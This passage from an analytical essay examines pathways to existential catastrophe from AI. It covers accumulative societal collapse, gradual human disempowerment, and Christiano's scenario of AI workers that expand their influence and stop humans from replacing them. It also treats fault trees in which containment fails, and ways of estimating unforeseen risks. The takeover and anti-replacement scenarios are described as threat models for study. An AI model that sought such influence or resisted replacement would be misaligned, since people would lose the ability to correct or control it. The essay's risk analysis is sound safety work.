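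The jump is also hard to reverse. If people bring c back to 0, x only falls to 1. The society stays in the bad state until c drops below −0.385, so people have to do more than undo the original harms. But the collapse isn't permanent in this equation, because a large enough reduction in c always restores the good state. The outcome would be existential only if something else prevented people from ever reducing c that far.

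### What warning signs can reveal

The last column of the table suggests a way to detect the danger before x moves much. Near a tipping point, a society takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so their effects overlap and x fluctuates more. If the disturbances stay the same, the variance of x (its average squared distance from the mean) grows roughly in proportion to the recovery time. At c = 0.3, the variance would be about 2.3 times as high as at the start. An analyst could look for this increase without knowing c or the equation.

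But these signals show only that a society is becoming less resilient, not when it will collapse. They can't predict a large shock from outside, such as a cyberattack, which could cause a collapse while c is still well below 0.385. If c rises fast, it may reach the tipping point before there is enough data to detect the change. Stronger disturbances can also increase the variance, which would produce a false alarm.

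All this assumes that someone has measured the right quantity consistently for a long time. For a collapse caused by AI, it isn't clear what that quantity would be. Kasirzadeh calls for systems to track accumulating harm, but treats the choice of warning signals as an open question.

### Whether accumulated harm would end in collapse

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilization, so a local crisis can become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that the world can't recover, because most economies and supply chains recovered. Connections between countries also help recovery, since less affected places can send aid.

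Past recoveries don't guarantee that societies would recover from a worse shock. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kasirzadeh's scenario and thinks societies have often corrected themselves when a technology caused trouble. But he warns against survivorship bias. People can only look back on a history that humanity survived, so past recoveries may make the world look safer than it is.

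The missing thresholds are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh says setting them would require risk assessments, historical precedents and expert judgment, and leaves the task to later work. Until someone does it, the hypothesis is hard to test, because any period without a collapse is compatible with it. Its defenders could make it testable by naming a measure of resilience in advance, such as how long hospitals and banks take to restore services after a major computer failure. If that time fell for years as AI spread, that would count against the hypothesis.

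The trigger could also be enough to cause the collapse by itself. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could start the collapse of a weakened society, but in her scenario the disturbance is an attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster for any society. If the attack would have destroyed a healthy society too, the collapse didn't depend on the earlier weakening, and the scenario is an example of a decisive pathway.

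In the equation, a sudden push of 0.5 has no lasting effect when c is 0.2 but causes a collapse when c is 0.3, so that collapse requires both the push and the accumulated pressure. Kasirzadeh would need to show that a society with more trust and less unemployment would survive the same attack. That is plausible, since people who trust each other probably cope better with a blackout, but she doesn't compare the two societies.

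### Losing control without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a pathway that needs no sudden event. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they tend to fail if they neglect people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever lived without it.

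If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, the economy will depend less on them. For over a century, about 60% of economic output in the United States has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Without wages, people would have much less influence over what the economy produces.

Governments would get their taxes from AI companies, so they would have less reason to care what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that live on oil revenue, which are often less accountable to their people. Even a dictator now needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, but AI could replace them as well. In culture, an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, but it could survive if AI systems kept spreading it.

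Competition drives the process. A company or country that insists on human decisions may fall behind one that doesn't, and the long waits in Claude's sessions at Anthropic show how such pressure can arise. The process doesn't require an AI system that plots against people, so aligning every individual system might not prevent it, as Kulveit warned in 2022.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy part of society to correct the others can just move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely on the government instead of the job market, but the government no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

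Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and this could lead to extinction.

This pathway could also look harmless at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise while AI takes over a growing share of tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who judged workers' position by their pay would be reassured for years. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also suggest measures such as AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

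*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulation, with a critical event that triggers the catastrophe. But in its example, AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive, which requires no such event. Better protection of power grids might prevent a perfect storm but would do nothing to stop AI from taking people's jobs.

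### Christiano's earlier version

Christiano told a similar story in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his account, AI would make people much better at getting what they can measure, which could slowly lead to catastrophe. A police force, for instance, might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes without making people safer. He thought it unlikely that AI would take its makers by surprise and quickly defeat everyone else.

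Christiano's essay also describes a more abrupt failure. Training may produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and these systems could eventually dominate and cause sudden breakdowns. The essay combines a slow failure, like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, with a sudden one whose causes build up slowly.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained how a slow change could become permanent. Suppose people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers. Together they would be much more powerful than humanity, so they could stop anyone who tried to replace them. Nearly everyone who does anything in the world, counting the AI workers, would also oppose going back. There need not be a particular day when it became too late, and this scenario fits Ord's definition of a catastrophe much less well than Kasirzadeh's scenario does.

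### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's main criticism of Kasirzadeh, and of Kulveit and colleagues, is that people in their scenarios hardly react. He says the feedback loops in these scenarios only make things worse, although people who lose jobs or freedom usually organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to get rules on the use of AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so humanity might not lose influence everywhere at once.

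He overstates how passive people are in these scenarios. Kasirzadeh's graph includes partial recoveries, and she describes citizens whose resistance to surveillance leads to more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution but think a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. They also argue that countries that limit AI could lose power to countries that don't, so differences between countries may not last.

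Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. His examples show that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed against a state that no longer needed its citizens' labour. Resistance seems most promising early, while strikes can still do damage.

Another possible defence is for people to own the AI companies, which would let them live on the profits and keep some control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is limited because the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many stayed rich.

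It is also debatable whether relative disempowerment would be an existential outcome if people lived well. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be, because humanity could no longer decide what to do with its resources. By the usual definition, this loss of control would be existential only if it were permanent. They explain well why control would be hard to regain, but give little evidence that regaining it would be impossible.

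Jedlička adds a possible break that doesn't depend on any new technology. In what he calls a "social singularity", people expect AI to transform the world and react so strongly that they change its course before it does. He compares this to a bank run, which can ruin a sound bank because customers believe it will fail. A mass movement could stop AI development or, if the authorities crushed it, strengthen their control for decades. Such upheavals often surprise even the people who take part in them, so AI measurements would give little idea of when one might come. He doesn't offer his account as a predictive model, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

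### Harms that nobody notices

People can't resist gradual harm if they don't notice it. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026), Li, Jiang and Liu argued that safety tests are badly suited to detecting slow harm because they mostly examine single answers. In their example, someone repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many conversations the chatbot may reinforce that view until the user finds it hard to consider another.

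Li and colleagues give several reasons why such harm escapes notice. Testers can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow loss of independent judgment leaves no comparable record. The cause is often unclear too, since using a chatbot may make someone lonelier, or loneliness may lead them to use it. Researchers running a long study also have to define what counts as harm and choose a suitable comparison. Averages can hide the problem as well. In one study of teenagers, social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and no difference for the rest.

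Social media research also gives some evidence for this feedback. One study found that people who got positive reactions to expressions of moral outrage were more likely to express outrage later. Checking posts one at a time could not reveal this change in behaviour.

The evidence on AI is thinner. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three weeks with an overly agreeable chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. In a four-week trial, researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and found that the assignment had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but their problems may have led them to use it more, rather than the other way around.

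Li and colleagues wrote a position paper, and they acknowledge that existing studies don't establish the full loop they describe, from flattery to disclosure of private information to manipulation. The studies also measure effects only on individuals, over a few weeks. They give good reason to look for slow harms, but they provide no evidence that such harms weaken governments or economies, a step required by both Kasirzadeh's argument and that of Kulveit and colleagues.

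## Estimating risk from causes that do not yet exist

Researchers can look for a slow harm once somebody suspects it, but not for the effects of a technology that nobody has thought of. An existential outcome might depend on such a technology, so a forecaster estimating the probability of that outcome has to leave room for causes that nobody can describe.

### What Popper's argument rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper thought this was impossible in one important sense. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the course of history. The core of his argument is short:

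1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, that predicting a discovery requires making at least part of it. If a forecaster in 1930 had described Szilard's chain reaction in enough detail to predict it, the forecaster would have had the idea three years before Szilard did.

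Many useful predictions don't need that much detail. The same forecaster could have noticed that physicists had found radioactivity and the atomic nucleus within the previous 35 years, and could have expected more surprises of that size. Physicists could also have estimated how powerful a nuclear bomb would be if anyone built one. Popper accepted conditional predictions like this one. His argument rules out describing in advance a complete causal pathway from today to an existential outcome if one step is an idea nobody has had yet, but it still allows a forecaster to estimate the probability that some such idea will turn up.

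The argument is also weaker when people already have part of the idea, as Szilard did in 1934. Today people can describe brain emulation in some detail and Byrnes's brain-like learning in outline, though nobody has built either. Forecasters can list causes like these and ask what else would have to happen before they led to a catastrophe.

### From a list of conditions to a probability

Engineers do this with fault trees, which start with an accident and work backwards to the events that could combine to cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, the first to use it on a large scale.

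A fault tree uses gates to show how events combine to cause another event. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with a 10% chance of failing independently of the other. If either pump can cool the reactor alone, an accident requires both to fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the reactor needs both pumps, one failure is enough, and the probability of an accident is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

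Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI system that improves itself, becomes superintelligent and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions meet at the top of the tree, and all of them have to hold:

1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. People build a first system that is able to start the process.
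3. Containment fails, so the superintelligence becomes powerful enough to dominate the world.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought rigorous estimates would take much more research. Invented probabilities can show how sensitive a tree like this is to its inputs. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%. It rises to 26% at 80% each and 74% at 95% each. A cautious forecaster who moves every estimate a little towards 50% can therefore make the risk look small without meaning to.

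The probability of each condition should be estimated assuming the earlier ones hold, because the conditions tend to go together. An AI system that can escape containment is probably also hard to deter. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although AI abilities usually rise together. Modelling all the connections is hard, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

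Sometimes it isn't clear whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI system before it starts to improve itself, such as safe goals and goals that stay the same as the system changes. One of these might be enough, or the system might need all four. Suppose each measure has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one success is enough, safety fails only when all four measures fail, a probability of about 6%. If the system needs all four, the probability is about 94%. In this example, the choice of gate matters far more than the exact probability of any single failure. Barrett and Baum mark such gates "AND/OR?" and suggest assigning a probability to each version.

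### A map of the debate about AI takeoff

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger diagram of the hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI. Users can enter their own probabilities in the accompanying software and see the results.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an essay from the same project, covers the period in which AI overtakes people. Its diagram has separate parts for an intelligence explosion and for a jump without self-improvement around the time machines can do almost all the economically relevant mental work that people do. In the essay's interpretation, Yudkowsky expects both, Christiano expects only the explosion, and Hanson expects neither. A diagram like this helps people find the assumption on which they disagree.

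The chance of a jump depends partly on which ingredient comes last. If it is software, a jump is more likely when few breakthroughs remain, because each one then covers more of the remaining distance. The last step could also be a "missing gear", without which everything else is nearly useless. The essay gives brain emulation as a likely example, since an emulation that is 99% complete can probably do far less than 99% of what a brain does.

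The project's plan was to count the remaining breakthroughs in three broad ranges.

| Breakthroughs still needed | New paradigms | Smaller breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| **Few** | 0–2 | 0–9 |
| **Intermediate** | 3–9 | 10–100 |
| **Huge number** | More than 10 | More than 100 |

The middle row comes from the history of AI. The essay counts three major paradigms so far and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs, and supposes that a similar number or somewhat more lie ahead. This gives the ranges some basis, but the essay has no settled definition of a breakthrough, and it assumes that the remaining ones are about equally large. That assumption now looks doubtful, because Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes accounted for most of the measured efficiency gains in language models. If breakthroughs differ that much in size, one could cause a jump even if a hundred remain.

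The diagram also simplifies by treating intelligence, ability and economic usefulness as one quantity. In their comments on the essay, the project's members illustrate the problem with a hypothetical language model whose accuracy on a test rises from 99% to 99.9% with more computing power, exactly on trend. The better model can plan a year ahead instead of a day, so it can run a company, while the earlier one could do little more than write news articles. A user who enters "no jump" because the test scores are on trend would miss the jump in usefulness.

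The diagram has two routes to an intelligence explosion, one through software and one through hardware. It leaves out a third, as acknowledged in the comments, in which the two loops can sustain themselves only together. This omission matters because Davidson and colleagues later judged software and chip technology more likely to accelerate together than alone. Someone who thought each loop too weak to sustain itself would have had to conclude from the diagram that there would be no explosion, even if the two combined were strong enough to cause one.

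### The branch nobody listed

The project's members noticed this gap, and adding the branch would be easy. Other gaps are harder to see because they follow from a definition or from the choice of subject.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), transformative AI arrives with probability p1, takes over with probability p2 and is misaligned with probability p3. An aligned system might still cause a disaster by accident, for instance through pollution whose dangers become apparent only later. If p4 is the chance of that, this route has a probability of

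p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

The model counts existential risk from AI only when there is a takeover. It therefore assigns zero probability to Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, in which many limited AI systems weaken society, and to a pandemic that terrorists create with AI's help.

Barrett and Baum's tree has gaps of this kind too. It covers only AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself, so it leaves out Byrnes's scenario if people finish the research. Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself. If people lived comfortably under such a system but could never regain control, the tree would show no catastrophe, even though a permanent loss of control can count as an existential outcome.

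Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop of 22 experts suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can still help people compare safety measures, but it is much less useful for showing that an AI system is safe enough to release. Nobody has an objective test for whether a list of scenarios is complete enough, and this problem is worst for loss of control, which has no past cases.

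Barrett and Baum try to allow for omitted causes by adding branches labelled "other", such as one for kinds of self-improving AI that nobody has described. Somebody still has to estimate how probable each of these branches is.

### A probability for the unforeseen

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. In Fodor's (2020) breakdown of that estimate, misaligned AI accounts for about ten percentage points, engineered pandemics for three, and unforeseen and "other" human-made risks for most of the rest. Ord put the unforeseen risks alone at about 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics.

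The 1 in 30 figure is Ord's personal judgment. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that his figures show only "the right order of magnitude", so 1 in 30 is compatible with anything from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

History offers some support for a residual of this size. A serious list of man-made threats to humanity written in 1930 would have left out nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and, outside fiction, intelligent machines. Nearly all the risk that Ord can name comes from technologies that nobody could have assessed a century ago, and it would be surprising if the list were now complete. But this history only supports the claim that people will discover new dangers. We can't use it to estimate how often such a danger ends in catastrophe, since none has so far.

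### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a large urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but if the urn contains one, Bostrom expects people to draw it eventually if research continues.

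He illustrates this with "easy nukes", a hypothetical world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. When physicists discovered fission, they had no control over how hard it would be to build a weapon. It turned out to require uranium or plutonium that only large organisations could produce. If it had been easy, the research would have looked much the same up to the point when somebody discovered that.

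A little arithmetic shows how much we can learn from the absence of black balls. Suppose every invention has the same chance q of being black, independently of the others. The chance of drawing n balls without a black one is

(1 − q)^n

If each invention has a 0.3% chance of being a black ball, the chance that 1,000 inventions are all harmless is about 5%. So after a thousand harmless inventions, a statistician would have reason to doubt that the chance per invention is above 0.3%. But if it is 0.3%, the next thousand inventions have a 95% chance of including a black ball. In general, a long safe record is compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a very high risk over an equally long future. The record may be even weaker evidence of safety than this, because of the survivorship bias that Jedlička warns about.

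The comparison is limited because inventors don't draw at random. They can avoid some kinds of research or develop a defence first. The danger of an invention also depends on who can get it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the probability of drawing a black ball in this sense would overstate the probability of an existential outcome.

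### Expecting to learn about new possibilities

Philosophers have also studied how someone should reason when their list of possibilities is incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this condition limited awareness. They say a person is aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in a decision without further research or reflection.

One of their examples comes from Australia in the 1920s, where an imported cactus, the prickly pear, was overrunning the land. An imagined conservationist wonders whether to release a moth that may eat it. She considers two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't. She hasn't thought of a third, that the moth will eat native plants instead and become a pest. The real moth destroyed the prickly pear, but some other species that Australians introduced to control pests did serious damage.

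Suppose the conservationist gives the two possibilities 80% and 20%. Then somebody mentions the native plants, and she gives that outcome 10%. A simple rule is to shrink the old probabilities in proportion, to 72% and 18%, so that one is still four times the other. But the thought that moths have different tastes might also make her doubt that this one likes cactus, and then the ratio should change. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* argues that rationality doesn't always require people to keep the ratios between their old probabilities fixed.

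Steele and Stefánsson agree with Popper that nobody can predict which new possibility will come to mind. But people can predict that they will become aware of more possibilities, and can recognise situations in which this is especially likely. One example is solar radiation management, a proposed way to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Even its supporters admit that scientists can't foresee all the effects of using it worldwide, so Steele and Stefánsson include the possibility of unforeseen discoveries in the decision itself.

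They also defend a principle called Awareness Reflection, which is roughly that people's current beliefs should match what they expect to believe on average once they are aware of more. A forecaster who raises their estimate of total risk every time somebody describes a new route to catastrophe, and who expects to hear of more such routes, should therefore raise the estimate in advance. However, people may also think of new safeguards, just as the conservationist might later have thought of a chemical that kills only the cactus, so the adjustment could be upward or downward.

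Researchers disagree about whether reasoning about unknown possibilities requires a new theory. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that ordinary probability theory can handle them with a catch-all category. On this view, when people become aware of a new possibility, they learn to distinguish something the category already covered. The practical difference for a forecaster seems small, because both approaches justify leaving room for unknown causes but neither determines how much.

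### A mixed model

A simple model can combine a present trend with the chance that something breaks it. All the numbers in the example below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose the risk of an existential outcome over the next 30 years is 5% if present trends hold throughout, and 20% if they break at any point. Breaks come at a constant rate of h per year, so the chance that none comes in 30 years is e^(−30h), where e is about 2.718. The total risk is then

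5% × e^(−30h) + 20% × (1 − e^(−30h))

| Yearly rate of breaks | Chance of a break in 30 years | Total risk | Chance of seeing no break in 10 years | Chance of seeing no break in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 9% | 6.3% | 97% | 86% |
| 1% | 26% | 8.9% | 90% | 61% |
| 3% | 59% | 13.9% | 74% | 22% |

The total more than doubles from the top row to the bottom one, although the risk within each regime stays the same. A forecaster therefore needs to know the rate of breaks, which the last two columns show is hard to estimate. Ten years without a break are likely at all three rates, and observing them favours a rate of 0.3% over 3% by only about 1.3 to 1. Fifty years without a break favour the lower rate by about 4 to 1, which is still far from conclusive.

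The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It treats every possible yearly probability, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. After n years without the event, the chance of it in the next year is

1 / (n + 2)

The chance of a break in the next year is 1/12, or about 8%, after ten quiet years and 1/52, or about 2%, after fifty. We can't apply the 8% to each of the next 30 years, because every further quiet year would lower it. Under the same rule, after n quiet years, the chance of at least one break in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). For the next 30 years, this is 73% after ten quiet years and 37% after fifty. In the mixed model, the total risk would be 16.0% or 10.6%, respectively.

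With so few observations, these results depend heavily on the starting assumption. Another standard assumption, which gives extra weight to probabilities near 0 and near 1, turns 1/12 into 1/22 and 1/52 into 1/102, roughly halving the estimates without any new evidence about AI.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a break. If the faster rise in Epoch's index since 2024 counts, the last ten years include one break, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of 2/12 for the next year instead of 1/12. But that change evidently didn't raise the risk from 5% to 20%, so it may be the wrong kind of event. The forecaster has to decide beforehand how large or dangerous a break must be, and a stricter definition leaves fewer past cases.

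AI Impacts' figure from other technologies, about 0.1% a year for a robust jump worth a century of progress, would raise the mixed model's total from 5% to only 5.4%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers whether such a low base rate applies to future AI, and concludes that specific stories about how a jump could happen seem unlikely. The arguments it finds most convincing are about thresholds, such as a level of coherent reasoning that makes many new abilities possible at once.

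Its example is asking a model to reason step by step, which helps only once the model is large enough. Performance with step-by-step reasoning improves smoothly with size, and the threshold is the size at which it overtakes performance with direct answers. This supports a low rate for jumps in measured ability, but the mixed model also needs the rate of breaks that catch people unprepared, and AI Impacts didn't count those.

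The assumption of a constant rate may also be wrong. If cheap chips let thousands of groups experiment, or AI takes over the search for new methods, breaks should become more common than in any past decade. The model also assigns the same risk to a break in year 29 as to one in year 2, although a late break leaves less time for a catastrophe within the 30 years.

### What a model like this is good for

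The forecaster can change one input at a time to see which assumption affects the total most. With breaks at 1% a year and a 20% risk after a break, the total is 8.9%. Raising the risk after a break to 50% brings the total to 16.7%, a larger increase than tripling the break rate would produce. If the risk after a break is only 2%, perhaps because the new kind of AI is easier to control, the total falls to 4.2%. People who argue about how often breaks happen may actually disagree about how dangerous a break would be.

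People can also use the model to decide what to watch for. Suppose the chance of a break is 1% a year, and a particular warning sign appears in the year before half of all breaks and in 5% of other years. Someone who sees the sign should raise their estimate of the chance of a break in the next year from 1% to about 9%. If the sign is that reliable, seeing it changes the estimate more than decades without a break would. The fission experiments of 1938 and 1939 were a sign of this kind.

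*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) suggests that evidence of AI systems substantially improving their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight would point towards a discontinuity. Anthropic rates Claude as still short of this. The test might also detect a discontinuity late or miss it entirely, and it wouldn't reveal Byrnes's small team. It could also be met without a discontinuity, because an AI system could start to improve itself without any change in the growth rule.

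The model is perhaps most useful for choosing between preparations. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. Better tests for language models would cut the risk from 5% to 3% if the trend holds, but would not reduce it if the trend breaks. Emergency plans and faster institutions, which Chan and colleagues recommend, would cut the risk by a fifth in either case.

| Yearly rate of breaks | Risk removed by better tests (percentage points) | Risk removed by emergency plans (percentage points) |
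|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Emergency plans are the better choice whenever the rate is above about 0.7% a year. A government that is confident the rate is above this threshold doesn't have to settle whether it is 1% or 3%. Jackson and colleagues argue more generally that two risk models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the possible responses in the same order, and that this agreement may matter more for the decision than an accurate estimate.

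This works only if the figures for the programmes' effects are roughly right, and those are invented too. But people usually know more about what a programme would do than about the chance of an undiscovered technology. They can also look for preparations that help in every regime, which doesn't require estimating h. For example, a hospital that can run without its computers is useful after a slow decline, a cyberattack or the sudden arrival of a new kind of AI.

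### Whether invented numbers do more harm than good

Many people would rather have no number than one without evidence behind it. A figure such as 8.9% looks like a measurement. Readers remember it and forget the assumptions behind it, and may judge later estimates by their distance from it. More detail can make this worse. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that a complicated model with poor data may give a false sense of accuracy, because its results can change sharply with assumptions that nobody can check.

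Such a model is also nearly impossible to check against outcomes. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but no existential outcomes are on record, and people build these models to prevent the first one. If one forecaster estimates 6% and another 14%, they will probably never find out who was closer.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions and comparing or averaging their results. Weather forecasters do this and give more weight to the models that have predicted best. Models of existential outcomes have no track record, so their weights would be one more judgment. A simple average of the three totals in the mixed model is 9.7%. Reporting the range from 6.3% to 13.9% seems more honest, because it shows how much the total depends on a rate that nobody knows.

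The usual reply to the objection is that leaving unknown pathways out of an estimate is also a judgment about them. A forecaster who adds up the known pathways and calls the result the total risk is implicitly giving the unknown ones a probability of zero. That number is also invented, and given the record of the last century, it is among the least plausible. Barrett and Baum likewise think that uncertainty about the inputs is a reason to quantify them carefully rather than give up.

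This reply is convincing against anyone who reports a total, but it doesn't justify any particular residual. By assuming a large enough chance of an unknown catastrophe, somebody could defend almost any policy, including a ban on research that might have prevented one. A forecaster who doesn't trust any figure for the unknown can instead report the 5% as the risk if present trends hold and state plainly that it isn't the total.
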